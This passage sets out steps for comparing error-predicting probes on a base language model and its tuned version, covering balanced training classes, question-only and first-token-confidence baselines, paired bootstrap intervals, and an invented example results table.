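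5. **Balance the training classes.** With 1,000 training questions, a model that is 90% accurate supplies 100 wrong answers and one that is 50% accurate supplies 500. Training both probes on 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers removes this difference. The test questions should stay as they are.

6. **Measure gains over two baselines.** The question-only baseline can use a strong text embedding, or a predictor trained on many models' results like that of Xiao and colleagues, provided that it doesn't see the answer. The output baseline for a pre-answer probe uses the highest probability and the entropy of the first answer token. In each case, the experimenter fits the same kind of classifier to the baseline alone and to the baseline with activations. Results on questions where the two models disagree, like those of Ashuach and colleagues, can supplement these gains, but there are far fewer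 such questions.

7. **Calculate paired intervals.** The paired bootstrap gives one interval for the difference between the models' AUROCs and another for the difference between their gains. If the models' AUROCs are near 0.80 and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, an experimenter needs about 5,400 evenly balanced questions for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.02 in raw AUROC.

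8. **Repeat the comparison on another set of factual questions.** This checks whether the order of the models depends on TriviaQA's mixture of topics and difficulties.

An invented result for a base model and its tuned version shows why the report should include the baselines as well as the gains:

| | Base | Tuned | Tuned minus base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.62 | 0.55 | −0.07 |
| Probe alone | 0.77 | 0.80 | +0.03 |
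| Question-only baseline | 0.71 | 0.76 | +0.05 |
| Question-only baseline with activations | 0.79 | 0.81 | +0.02 |
| Gain over question-only baseline | 0.08 | 0.05 | −0.03 |
| First-token confidence | 0.74 | 0.70 | −0.04 |
| First-token confidence with activations | 0.78 | 0.81 | +0.03 |
| Gain over first-token confidence | 0.04 | 0.11 | +0.07 |

The probe's raw AUROC is 0.03 higher after tuning, but the question text alone also predicts the tuned model's errors better, and adding the activations to the text improves prediction less than it did before tuning. Adding the activations to first-token confidence helps more after tuning, mainly because that confidence has become a worse predictor. Even if the paired intervals excluded zero for all these differences, the raw increase would be poor evidence that tuning had improved the model's information about what it knows.
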